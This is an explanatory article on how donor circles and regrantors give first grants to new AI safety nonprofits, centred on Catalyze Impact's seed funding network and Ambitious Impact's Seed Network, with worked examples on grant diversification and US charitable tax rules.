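# Seed Funding Circles for New AI Safety Nonprofits: How Donor Networks and Regrantors Make Early Grants

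## What a seed funding circle is and why donors form one

A seed funding circle is a group of donors who review new organisations together and give them their first grants. An organiser collects a small batch of proposals, sends it to every member and arranges for them to question the founders. Each member then decides alone whether to fund each organisation, so one member can support a proposal that another rejects.

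Donors form seed funding circles in several charitable fields. In AI safety, which works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, the clearest example is the *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*. Catalyze Impact, an incubator that recruits founders and helps them start organisations, opened the network at the end of 2024. The network's members either pick grants themselves or defer to regrantors, experts who decide on a donor's behalf.

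### What a new organisation needs

Founders of a new AI safety nonprofit ask for money before they have done much that a donor could check. Of the eleven organisations Catalyze Impact introduced from its winter 2024/25 programme in London, eight were nonprofits or expected to become one, and five of those eight listed a single founder. Three gave their legal form only as "most likely" nonprofit. Anchor Research, which tests how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks, had a US fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own. The groups sought from $50,000, the low end of Anchor Research's request, to about $700,000 for the first year of More Light, which protects insiders at AI companies who speak up. Luthien, which builds tools to contain AI systems that may act against their operators, wanted $500,000 and already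 had a seed grant for part of it.

EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, argues that even a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. It also expects more people to try founding something if early money becomes reliable, because most would-be founders now weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. EA Funds was raising money for this kind of grant when it made the argument, so its claims warrant some skepticism.

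The field around these teams has much more money than they do. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated in November, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gave about $409 million across 232 grants in 2025, or nearly $1.8 million a grant. The funders in its table gave about $566 million between them in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Both totals are rough, because some grants between funders are counted twice and at least one sizeable foundation has no figure for 2025. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. Funders of smaller projects gave far less than Coefficient Giving in 2025. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, moved about $6 million to 144 projects, or some $41,000 each, while the Long-Term Future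 Fund, for years a main source of small early grants, recorded only 20 grants worth $1.2 million in total.

Large funders have a practical reason not to make small grants. A $50,000 grant and a $5 million grant both require someone to talk to the founders, read the plan and consider what could go wrong, but the larger one moves a hundred times as much money. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says staff time is the main constraint on the work. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars, most of it held up because very few people can find and vet opportunities.

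That gap has narrowed since 2024. Under Project Tailwind, a call for founders launched in September 2026, Coefficient Giving offers "pre-seed" grants of $200,000 to $2 million and accepts teams that have not yet set up a legal entity. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 and, according to Manifund, decides in about four weeks. A circle is therefore no longer the only option for a new team. The shortage is also sometimes of applicants rather than money. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done. This helps explain why an incubator, which produces applicants, would also run a circle.

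The case for circles is stronger from the donor's side. Someone with a full-time job and $20,000 a year to give hears mostly about organisations that already have a communications team. EA Funds points out that such donors end up funding whatever is easiest to find, which tends to be what needs the money least. A circle introduces them to unfamiliar teams when a modest cheque is a large share of the team's budget.

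### Three things people mean by "pooled"

Donors who say they "pool" their giving may be sharing proposals and vetting, combining their money, or letting someone else choose the grants. These are separate choices with different benefits.

Sharing proposals and due diligence (checks on a team, its plan and its finances) saves work for donors and founders. If ten donors each spend fifteen hours evaluating the same team, they spend 150 hours in total, and the founders answer the same questions ten times. If one donor does the checks and circulates the notes, the other nine can each spend an hour or two reading them and put their remaining effort into questions the notes leave open. Each donor still controls their own money and can decide not to give. However, any error in the notes reaches all ten donors.

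When donors pool their money, each grant includes some of everyone's contribution. For example, Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation runs a pooled fund called Shared Horizons with money from well over a dozen donors. A person who gives $5,000 to such a fund pays for a small part of every grant it makes. Doing this without a fund would be impractical, because each donor would have to send a tiny transfer to every founder, and founders don't want to handle dozens of tiny transfers from strangers.

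Donors who pool their money often delegate the choice of grants too, since a fund's managers have to choose on behalf of all its donors, but donors can do either without the other. On Manifund, a donor can give money to a named regrantor whose judgement they trust. In the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a set of evaluators recommended grants for two wealthy funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who each funded his own share, with Tallinn giving $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. A group of friends can also pool their money and vote on how to spend it, so that each keeps a say.

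In most circles, members share only proposals and vetting. A member who defers to a regrantor also lets the regrantor make the funding decision, usually for one round, and can take it back in the next. An organiser who advertises a "pooled" circle could mean either arrangement, so a prospective member should ask which one it is.

### Hits-based giving

Circles for new organisations usually ask members to accept that most of their grants will achieve little. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the reasoning in *Hits-Based Giving*, an April 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He was willing to fund work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature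 deaths is as good as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

The example shows only that a risky grant can match a safe one. Karnofsky gave three reasons to think the best grants will often be risky. First, some past grants succeeded on such a scale that one of them could make up for a long list of failures in a portfolio. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was, on one historian's account, the sole funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Second, philanthropists need neither profits nor votes, so they can back early and unpopular ideas that companies and governments avoid. Third, he compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few investments pay for all the rest.

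The historical argument is weaker than it looks because it includes successes but leaves out failed attempts. Karnofsky acknowledged this survivorship bias in a footnote, but replied that he had not drawn his cases from a huge space of possibilities. He also noted that he had chosen them for the size of their effect, not for whether the effect was good. The venture capital analogy has a different problem, which is that success is harder to recognize in AI safety. Investors eventually learn which companies succeeded, but founders of AI safety nonprofits, as Coefficient Giving warns them, can't use rising revenue to judge whether their work is going well, and their goal is to prevent a catastrophe. A donor may therefore fund a hit and not know it for years, or mistake another grant for one.

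Much of the essay lists ordinary rules of prudence that Karnofsky thought a hits-based funder should relax. Such a funder does not require strong evidence, since projects with strong evidence have probably attracted other money already. It does not defer to expert opinion, though it should worry if no expert agrees with it. It accepts controversy and makes grants that it cannot fully justify in writing. It also tolerates conflicts of interest that other funders would forbid. Karnofsky lived with people in the same intellectual circle as some of his advisers and applicants, and argued that excluding friends would shut out some of the best ideas.

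He also warned that actual overconfidence, as opposed to the appearance of it, would be "extremely detrimental". He advised funders to disclose their connections, look for the best counter-arguments before deciding, and consider a project's worst plausible result along with its best. He also advised them to be wary of a superficially exciting project that nobody else supports, because others may have turned it down for good reasons. This last warning applies directly to circles, where a member may see a proposal after several larger funders have declined it. Members can easily ask who else has looked at the proposal and what they said, then share the answers with everyone through notes.

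Karnofsky also advised keeping the number of decision-makers small, because he thought a compromise among many people with different views was likely to be defensible but unlikely to have an extraordinary upside. This concern applies mainly to donor groups that vote. In a circle that shares only proposals and vetting, one enthusiastic member is enough to fund an unusual idea. One member can also fund a harmful idea that all the others rejected, so members have reason to tell each other why they declined a proposal.

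He aimed the approach at major philanthropists with time to study a field, and doubted that public write-ups would give smaller donors enough reason to follow. A circle tries to give those smaller donors some of the study they lack. A few hours of reading and a call with the founders may not be enough, and members who think they aren't can defer.

### What spreading the money does

Suppose that 5% of early grants are hits, that each dollar in a hit produces $20 of good, and that every other grant produces nothing. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find the real hit rate. The evidence from AI safety comes later, with the record of early grants.

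A donor with $60,000 makes five grants of $12,000. Each has a 95% chance of failing, so the chance that all five fail is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the donor instead makes sixty grants of $1,000, the chance that all sixty fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

The two donors have the same expected value, although the second seems far better off. Five grants contain an average of a quarter of a hit, and a hit is worth $240,000, so the expected value is $60,000. Sixty grants contain an average of three hits worth $20,000 each, which is also $60,000. In general, a donor who splits a budget *B* equally among *n* grants, with hit rate *p* and a payoff of *H* per dollar in a hit, can expect *n* × *p* × (*B*/*n*) × *H*, which simplifies to *BpH* because *n* cancels. The number of grants does affect the spread of possible results. If the grants succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation is *BH*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*),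 which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of grants.

| Number of grants | Chance of no hit, if 5% are hits | Chance of no hit, if 10% are hits | Standard deviation per dollar given, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 59% | $1.95 |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | $1.38 |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | $0.97 |
| 60 | 5% | 0.2% | $0.56 |

A circle that shows its members ten proposals a year does little to make their results more consistent. Even a member who funds all ten has a 60% chance of backing no hit that year. To spread their money over sixty grants, members must either give for many years or pool their money.

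If twelve donors each fund five different teams, they fund sixty in total, and the world gets the same range of outcomes as if they had put everything in one fund. The only difference is that the credit is spread less evenly among them. A donor who cares about total good, and not about having personally backed a winner, gains nothing from evening out the credit.

Donors still have a practical reason to want more grants, which is to learn whether they choose well. A donor with a 10% hit rate, twice the average, will see no hits in five grants 59% of the time, while an average donor will see none 77% of the time. Five failures are therefore almost no evidence about a donor's judgement, and donors who expect quick feedback may give up without good reason. Sixty grants are enough to tell the two donors apart fairly well, if somebody can recognise a hit.

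Expected value per dollar rises only if selection improves, however widely donors spread their money. If shared checks raise the hit rate from 5% to 6%, each dollar does 20% more good on average. A fund that charges 5% on top of its grants has to raise the hit rate to 5.25% before its donors break even. The model also treats the worst result as zero, though some grants could do harm. If 2% of grants did harm half as large as the good of a hit, the expected value of a dollar would fall from $1.00 to $0.80. Screening out those grants would then be worth as much as finding 20% more hits.

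Assuming that grants succeed or fail independently is also generous. AI safety projects often rest on the same beliefs about how AI will develop, and if those beliefs are wrong, many grants fail together. Sixty grants to teams that share the same beliefs are therefore much riskier than the table suggests.

### How the money legally moves

Once a member decides to give, US law determines who has final authority over the grant based on how the money is sent to the team.

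The simplest route is a direct gift to an organisation that already holds charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The donor decides whether to give, and the charity then controls the money. If a new team does not have that status yet, the donor can write the founders a personal cheque, but without a tax deduction. *Conduit Organizations*, a training text for US tax officials by Huetter and Brockner, explains that this is because the law treats money earmarked for a particular individual as a gift to that individual.

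Other donors give from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity called the sponsoring organisation. They take the tax deduction when they pay in and suggest grants later. The IRS, the US tax authority, says the sponsoring organisation has legal control as soon as the donor contributes, and the donor keeps only "advisory privileges". The Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* quotes the statute, which requires the sponsoring organisation to own and control the account. In testimony on abuses of charitable giving, the IRS said the charity must have the right to disregard the donor's advice. If promoters use such a fund to manufacture deductions or benefit donors' families, the IRS can disallow the deduction, tax those involved or revoke the charity's tax exemption.

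A fiscal sponsor serves teams that have no charitable status. The donor gives to the sponsor, which pays the project's bills or passes the money on as a grant. The sponsor makes the final decision, even if every donor named the project on the transfer. For seed grants of $2 million or more, Coefficient Giving expects a team to have a legal entity or be ready to set one up quickly, either directly or through a sponsor.

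A charity that regrants money has to keep this control for two reasons. One is to protect its own tax exemption. In *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), the IRS let a charity keep its exemption after passing funds to organisations without exempt status, because it limited the money to specific projects that furthered its own purposes, retained discretion over how recipients used the money, and kept records to prove it. *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966) applies similar conditions to gifts that a US charity solicits for a foreign organisation's project, which matters for teams in London or Berlin. The charity must have reviewed and approved the project and must control the contributions.

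The other reason is the donor's tax deduction, which requires a gift *to* the charity and not merely through it. Huetter and Brockner discuss two court cases that show the difference. In one, donors to a mission had four particular missionaries in mind, but the court allowed the deduction because the mission pooled all contributions and paid them out according to need. In the other, parents paid a foundation their children's school fees plus 15%, and the court denied the deduction because the foundation forwarded the fees to the schools. A donor may hope that the money reaches a certain team, as long as the charity is free to send it elsewhere.

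The same rule applies to regrantors. Someone who directs grants from a US charity's account may choose freely in practice, but legally they only recommend grants, and the charity can refuse. A circle member keeps full control of their money only until they give it away or put it into a donor-advised fund. If they then use that fund to support a project under a fiscal sponsor, the charity that runs the fund and then the sponsor can each refuse the grant, and the founders have to wait for both decisions.

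## The Catalyze Impact circle for AI safety founders

In 2023, Catalyze Impact was raising money on Manifund for a pilot incubation programme. Its proposal said that one of the likelier ways the pilot could fail was that the new organisations would find too little funding, either straight after the programme or a few years later. To address this, Catalyze planned to bring donors together in a circle before the founders needed them.

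### The terms

Catalyze Impact announced a circle for individuals and representatives of organisations who can give at least $15,000 a year. Ambitious Impact's Seed Network, an older circle mostly for charities outside AI, asked for $10,000 a year, according to a comment in the forum discussion *Who was the funder that counterfactually resulted in LEEP*. Catalyze's members can skip any round. Catalyze expected to hold two rounds a year with three to six proposals in each, mostly from its own programme. It thought $50,000 to $300,000 from the circle could launch an organisation.

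It estimated that a round would take a member 2 to 10 hours. A member who spends two hours on six proposals has 20 minutes for each, enough to read a summary and form a first impression, while one who spends ten hours on three has 3 hours and 20 minutes for each. Neither has time to check references or test a research plan properly, so both depend heavily on what Catalyze has already learned about the founders.

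Members can also defer to independent regrantors. In the announcement, Catalyze did not explain whether members pick their regrantor, whether anyone pays the regrantors, or whether a regrantor may turn down every proposal. The last point matters most, because a regrantor who has to spend the money in the current round can only rank the proposals.

The minimum donation of $15,000 a year is small compared with the grants. Funding a single $300,000 grant would take the full annual minimum from 20 members, or half of it from 40 members if each saved the rest for the second round. Under Catalyze's figures, a round could range from three grants of $50,000, which would use the annual minimum from ten members, to six grants of $300,000, which would cost $1.8 million and use the annual minimum from 120. Unless the circle is very large, it therefore needs a few members who give far more than the minimum.

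Alongside the circle, Catalyze opened an investor network for venture capitalists and angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies) who can invest $20,000 or more a year. They hear pitches from start-ups that have typically taken no investment before. As in the circle, the pitches come mostly from the incubator, and members can decline them all. Catalyze offered regrantors only to donors. It made a partly commercial case to investors, citing a projection that the market for technology that makes AI safer to use and govern would reach $276 billion by 2030. Investors hope to make a profit, so they need a company with something to sell, while donors can support work that will never have customers, such as More Light's protection of insiders who speak up.

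### From application to payment

The process for the February 2025 round began the summer before, and founders had until 8 September to apply, according to Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open*. Catalyze wanted people with technical experience, the ability to run an organisation, or some of both. Applicants needed either a preliminary plan for a research organisation or a willingness to join someone else's.

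In November and December, participants worked online on joint projects to find out whether they would make good co-founders. Towards the end, they decided whether to commit to a partner, and Catalyze assessed whether each pair should continue. The next phase took place in London in January. Founders could request a stipend, consult mentors and prepare to raise money.

Catalyze recruited donors at the same time. Donors who expressed interest by 10 January could join coordination and networking before the round. In early February, five months after the application deadline, the nonprofits presented their proposals to the circle and the companies pitched to the investor network.

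Founders may then wait much longer for charitable status. In the spring of 2025, Luthien had applied but was still waiting. Its founder, Dhyani, used its fundraising page, *Luthien*, to ask Manifund to act as fiscal sponsor so that he could apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund agreed, for 5% of any grant, but the Fund then let him apply while Luthien's application for charitable status was pending. In early 2026, Luthien was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether gifts to it were tax-deductible.

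### A hypothetical round

Because each member decides alone, the gifts may not add up to workable budgets. Suppose twelve members each bring $20,000 to a round with three proposals. Team A asks for $150,000, Team B for $100,000 and Team C for $200,000, and each could start work with half the amount it requested.

Eight members choose for themselves. Five give everything to A, two split their money equally between A and B, and one gives nothing. The other four defer to the same regrantor, who has $80,000 to allocate and thinks C is the best of the three.

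| Team | Request | Gifts from members who choose | Total if the regrantor backs C | Total if the regrantor fills gaps in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| B | $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| C | $200,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $0 |

If the regrantor gives all $80,000 to C, only A can start, and $100,000 of the $220,000 the circle has given away has gone to two teams that cannot use it yet. If the regrantor waits for the other members to decide, $30,000 completes A's budget and $50,000 takes B to 70%. Two teams start, but the expert's favourite gets nothing. In the first case, the member who gave nothing could have let C start too by giving it the last $20,000 of the $100,000 it needed.

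Members can avoid much of this by making conditional pledges, such as "$20,000 to C if others bring it to $80,000", or by asking the regrantor to decide last. They could agree on this during Catalyze's coordination before the round, though Catalyze did not announce a rule for proposals that fall short.

Luthien's budget shows how partial funding affects a team. Dhyani first thought another $5,000 would make him reasonably confident of hiring a second full-time person. In May 2025, after budgeting for the coming year, he raised that threshold to $100,000. The full $500,000 would have paid for four hires. With less, he chose to make the money last until he had a useful product to test.

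### What the first cohort raised

Catalyze Impact (2025) reported that the pilot drew over 200 applicants and ended with eleven organisations. The table lists what each organisation sought when Catalyze introduced it, and the funding from the circle that Catalyze later reported on Manifund.

| Organisation | Amount sought | Circle money, by Catalyze's count |
|---|---|---|
| Luthien | $500,000 | nearly $190,000 |
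| Lyra Research | $100,000 | $110,000, as Coordinal Research |
| Unnamed company (for-profit) | $400,000 | joined Lyra's founder in Coordinal Research |
| Wiser Human | $400,000 | $15,000 |
| More Light | about $700,000 | no figure |
| Aintelope | $475,000 | no figure |
| AI Leadership Collective | $264,000 for six months, or $532,000 for a year | no figure |
| Live Theory | $100,000 to $500,000 | no figure |
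| Anchor Research | $50,000 to $200,000 | no figure |
| TamperSec (for-profit) | up to $1.5 million, plus $500,000 for a separate project | not applicable |
| Netholabs (for-profit) | no figure | not applicable |

Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research and Jacques Thibodeau, who had been building the unnamed company, co-founded Coordinal Research, a nonprofit that automates safety research. The teams that became candidates for donations had asked for between $3.0 million and $3.8 million in total, including Mehta's and Thibodeau's original requests. Catalyze reported that three of the teams had received $315,000, roughly a tenth of that amount. The teams may have received more, because Catalyze presented the three as examples and wrote elsewhere that "a number of" the organisations had received initial funding.

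Most of the reported money went to Luthien, mostly through one grant. Catalyze credited its circle with nearly $190,000 within two months of Luthien's start. Dhyani reported almost the same total, about $187,000, but said $150,000 of it was a one-time seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The rest came from individuals who gave about $5,000 to $20,000 each, which implies between two and seven donors.

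The Fund may belong to the circle, which is open to organisations, or Catalyze may have counted a grant that Luthien found another way. In either case, a professional funder supplied 80% of the money in the circle's best-known success. Without that grant, the reported total for all three organisations falls to about $165,000, which equals the minimum annual contributions of eleven members. Catalyze's introduction was very valuable if the Fund would not otherwise have heard of Luthien, but the Fund might easily have found Dhyani itself, since he had already worked in AI safety research.

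A later version of Dhyani's funding page for Luthien adds a $30,000 speculative grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His Manifund account shows $170,470 in donations to Luthien, including one of $125,000. *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use* itemises about $164,000 of spending, 87% of it on salaries and related costs.

The nonprofit then became a company. Luthien (2026) gave speed as the main reason. It had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco programme that accepts only for-profit organisations, and found grant cycles slower than the market it wanted to influence. It contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and decided case by case what to do with each grant. Dhyani wrote a post-mortem on his own work and left the product to the new company under Scott Wofford. He started another nonprofit project with about $30,000 in leftover Luthien funds, according to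 Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, and that project has since raised about $205,000 on Manifund.

This result is hard for a donor to judge. The organisation that members paid to start no longer exists in the form they funded, but its product survived and other donors backed the founder again. Members also took the early risk without the claim on future profits that an investor would have had. A circle that funds teams that might become companies should agree in advance on what happens to unspent donations if they do.

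Wiser Human, which tests safeguards against AI agents that misbehave, received much less. It sought $400,000 and got $15,000 from the circle, the minimum a member gives in a year. Longterm Wiki's *Develop technical framework for human control mechanisms for agentic AI systems* lists another $10,000 from Manifund. Together the two sums cover about 6% of the request. Wiser Human spent all the Manifund money on computing, mainly for 60,000 tests. Its co-founder Francesca Gomez still credited the incubator with helping to produce the material for later, larger grant applications, but she did not say whether they succeeded.

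TamperSec, which builds tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware, depended less on Catalyze. Its founder had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before the programme began. By the time Catalyze introduced the company, its supporters also included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Impact Academy and a programme run by Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor. TamperSec later advertised three jobs with stock options, so it probably had money or expected some soon. It is unclear how much of that money, if any, came from Catalyze's investors. TamperSec had so many backers that its progress would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

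### Results against the pilot's targets

Catalyze published targets when it first sought money for the pilot. The most demanding was that at least 30% of the incubated organisations would each raise over $1 million within a year. With eleven organisations, at least four would have had to raise that much.

Catalyze's later update did not report on this target, and the figures it gave are far below $1 million. Luthien's reported donations come to about $388,000 even if none overlap. TamperSec or Netholabs could have passed $1 million with private investment, but at least two others would also have had to pass it for the pilot to meet its target. The pilot probably missed the target, but nobody has published enough figures to confirm this.

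Catalyze also wanted at least three in five participants to find a co-founder through the programme and still be working with them four months after it ended. But seven of the eleven organisations listed a single founder when Catalyze introduced them. Mehta and Thibodeau partnered later, which counts in the programme's favour. Its two-year target of at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences runs until early 2027.

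Participants estimated that the programme had accelerated their work by about 11 months on average, and 85% rated the London phase at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. These answers suggest that founders found the help useful, but they are weak evidence of how much difference the programme made. Founders cannot observe what would have happened without it, and Catalyze was still a source of contacts and money for them when it asked.

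Catalyze had also set its targets for a much larger programme than the one it ran. It had budgeted $635,000 for up to 20 participants, with two months in London, and thought it would need at least $260,000 for a reduced version. By the spring of 2024 it had raised about $130,000 and decided to go ahead with an adjusted programme, with one month scheduled in London. Missing the $1 million target is less damning given that Catalyze had only about a fifth of its planned budget, but a prospective circle member should still expect sums closer to Luthien's than to the target.

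### The incubator chooses what members see

Catalyze admits the founders, assesses the pairs, helps them prepare to raise money and presents most of the proposals. It also made the money they raise one of its measures of success, so when a member turns down a proposal, this hurts Catalyze's results as well as the founders. This can distort what members hear even if Catalyze's staff are honest, because people who have spent three months helping a team will usually want it to do well, and may describe a serious weakness as something the founders are working on.

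Members also choose from a narrow selection. A member may correctly pick the best of five proposals when all five are worse than an organisation that never applied to Catalyze. In its original proposal, Catalyze acknowledged a medium likelihood that money spent on the programme would do less good than money spent on other projects or existing organisations. This was about its own budget, but the same question applies to every donation made through the circle.

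The best argument for letting an incubator supply the proposals is that it knows the founders. Catalyze has watched them work together, disagree and change their plans, so it knows more about them than a donor could learn from a call. This helps members only if Catalyze also shares bad news, including why it stopped supporting other teams and which of the remaining teams it would fund last.

As a further safeguard, Catalyze's 2023 proposal included an outside panel of experts "with diverse opinions". Before founders entered the programme, the panel would judge the research directions on their path to impact, room to grow and overall promise. Catalyze was still setting up the panel at the time, and does not say in its later accounts of the pilot whether the panel took part.

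Regrantors provide another check because they have no need to defend Catalyze's choice of founders. They may know the field well enough to notice that a better-funded group is already doing the same work. But if they can choose only among the proposals in the round, they cannot fund work that no proposal covers. Their independence also depends on who they are, and Catalyze did not identify them in its announcement.

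Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Ryan Kidd, who gave Catalyze $15,000 through Manifund in 2023, disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and had co-founded the London office where it hoped to work. He also disclosed that he co-directed MATS, a research training programme whose alumni he expected to apply. He later made a grant to Luthien. Luthien's founder and both founders of Coordinal are MATS alumni.

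Kidd publicly disclosed both his connections to Catalyze and his doubts about it. He said that nobody on its core team seemed to have significant experience of grantmaking in AI safety, and recommended that it recruit an adviser who did. He also worried that there might be too few strong researchers to found many viable organisations, and that some projects might advance AI capabilities more than safety. Circle members could ask their regrantors to disclose their own interests and doubts.

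Decisions by outside funders are also useful evidence if the funders made them independently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to Luthien is some reassurance that the team appealed to people beyond the incubator. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's much larger grant would be stronger evidence if it were clear that the Fund had done its own checks instead of relying on Catalyze's.

Catalyze could reduce the problem with little effort by adding one or two proposals from outside its programme to each round. Its terms already allow this, since they say only that proposals come "primarily" from the incubator. Members could then compare its graduates with outside applicants. If they consistently preferred the outsiders, Catalyze would also learn something useful about its selection.

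### The circle in 2026

In September 2025 Catalyze was hiring people to run its programmes and find founders. Each hire would be its second or third employee. It planned to open a US office by the end of that year and to run several programmes annually from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in AI safety. It still listed its funding networks as part of what it offered founders. By then it said the main shortage was of talented founders and wrote that "funding exists", whereas in 2023 it had worried that its graduates would not find funding.

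Catalyze first planned two rounds a year, which would have meant about four by the end of 2026. All the money it has reported went to organisations from the first programme, and it is unclear whether the circle has held a round in 2026. Catalyze did not name the regrantors in its posts from 2024 and 2025, or give the number of members, the share who defer, or the total they have granted. Without those figures, an outsider cannot compare the regrantors' choices with those of members who decided for themselves.

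## Ambitious Impact's Seed Network

Catalyze modelled much of its circle on the Seed Network, which Ambitious Impact, a London incubator, runs for teams leaving its Charity Entrepreneurship programme. When Catalyze opened its circle, the Seed Network had been giving new charities their first grants for at least four years, mostly in global health and animal welfare. Ambitious Impact was itself called Charity Entrepreneurship until February 2024 and still reports under that name. In its annual report, Charity Entrepreneurship (2025) describes the network as about thirty individual donors, with no institutions. Most early members had chosen well-paid jobs in order to give money away, and joined at the invitation of staff or former participants.

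### How a round works

Ambitious Impact chooses ideas before it chooses founders. In 2024 its researchers recommended four of around 240 global health ideas and three of about 130 farmed animal ideas. The incubator then picks 10 to 20 participants for each programme from thousands of applicants. For eight weeks, participants test ideas and potential co-founders through small joint projects. At the end, each team writes a proposal with a budget, and staff comment on it before it goes to the seed network.

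Twice a year, members receive research reports and proposals for four to eight new charities, according to Ambitious Impact's *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities*. They attend a short meeting, then decide separately which charities to fund, if any. Most spend 2 to 10 hours on a round and give $10,000 to $200,000 a year. When the network first invited applications from new members, they had about nine days to decide. The grant often goes into a bank account that a US fiscal sponsor opens for the charity. Catalyze's rounds work the same way but also include regrantors.

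Charity Entrepreneurship announced the latest of these three cohorts in December 2025:

| Cohort | Charities | Seed funding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2024 | 4 | $647,000 | $162,000 |
| February to April 2025 | 5 | over $650,000 | $130,000 |
| Announced December 2025 | 4 | $696,000 | $174,000 |

The first two cohorts fell in one financial year, so if members supplied all the money, they gave about $43,000 each on average that year. The incubator planned three rounds for 2026 and wants to launch about 20 organisations a year. At the average grant in the table, roughly $153,000, that would cost about $3 million a year, or $100,000 from each of thirty members. The network would have to grow or its members would have to give much more. Donors with less to give can contribute to the same seed grants through a pooled fund, which is listed in Giving What We Can's *AIM*.

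Roughly 85% of participants secure funding for their first year, according to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), so members turn down few teams. Ambitious Impact has rejected nearly all ideas and applicants before members see a proposal, so members mainly provide money and do little of the selection. This may disappoint donors who join a circle to exercise their own judgement, but they should expect it if the incubator selects well.

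### How many charities succeed

Ambitious Impact tells donors that around 20% of seed-stage charities close within two years. Samantha Kagel, its chief executive, told Coefficient Giving in July 2026 that the figure was about 25%. If these rates and the 85% all apply to teams, then of every 100 teams that finish the programme, 85 get a first year of funding and 64 to 68 are still running two years later.

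Kagel thought the closure rate could be higher, since a hits-based portfolio should contain many failures. She separates charities whose idea was wrong from those whose team carried out a good idea badly. The Maternal Health Initiative had the first problem. Its intervention for women after childbirth had a large body of research behind it, but the team collected its own data and found that earlier studies had tracked the wrong outcomes. The charity closed, and Kagel was fairly happy with that result. Bad execution often means the co-founders fell out, so the programme now tries to provoke disagreements early, while participants can still change partners. She worries more about charities that carry on for years with middling results than about either kind of failure.

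Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) gives the incubator's fullest breakdown of how its charities were doing, written when it had launched 23. It estimated that 40% matched or beat the most cost-effective charities in their fields. Another 40% were in a "steady state", either doing some good but less than the top group, or with results that were hard to judge. The last 20% had closed or might close. Every charity was placed in the steady-state group by default for its first year, which makes that group look healthier than the evidence could establish.

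Readers of the post were impressed but sceptical. One called the success rates "implausibly good" for charities so young and small, and noted that the post was also advertising for applicants. Another asked whether the measurement was circular. If an incubator picks ideas because its research rates them highly, then uses the same research to rate the charities, most of them will look good unless the founders do the work badly. Joey Savoie, the co-founder who then ran the incubator, agreed that this was a real concern and said the answer was evaluation by outsiders with no reason to favour his charities. He also thought a high success rate was plausible because few charities compete on impact, and because he counted a charity spending $1 million a year as a success if it was twice as effective as the best alternatives, even though an investor would hardly notice a company that size.

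Outsiders have since supplied some of that evidence. By March 2025, GiveWell had funded nine of the charities, almost 20% of those launched, including $7.5 million in new funding for five of them in the previous year. That share is lower than 40%, but GiveWell doesn't fund animal charities, and a grant from it is not the same as a top rating. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (September 2025), Savoie said about a third of the incubator's charities become leaders in their field, compared with roughly one in ten started by other founders or incubators in the same movement. He added that part of the advantage was reputation, since some funders prefer an Ambitious Impact charity to an identical one from elsewhere. The money these charities later raise therefore overstates their quality. Giving What We Can knows of no impact-focused evaluator that has assessed the incubator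 as a whole.

Such an assessment would have to include the cost of the incubator, which spent £3.95 million on this and several other programmes in the year to March 2025. Seed donors benefit from its research, recruitment and training without paying for them, because large foundations cover most of the cost. Dividing a charity's results by its seed grant alone would make the network look much more cost-effective than it is.

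### The Lead Exposure Elimination Project

The network's best-known success is the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), which Lucia Coulter and Jack Rafferty founded after the 2020 programme. LEEP buys paint in local shops and has it tested for lead, then takes the results to governments and manufacturers. It helps officials write and enforce limits, and helps companies find lead-free ingredients. It won its first policy change, in Malawi, after eight months.

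A handful of members funded LEEP at the start. Some stayed anonymous, while others worked closely with the founders and eventually joined the board. According to *Who was the funder that counterfactually resulted in LEEP*, the charity would not have launched without their $60,000. The post was meant to recruit new members, and the founders might have found the money elsewhere a few months later, but the claim is believable because no larger funder had looked at LEEP yet. The $60,000 was about 3% of the $1.88 million the network had given to all its charities by March 2023.

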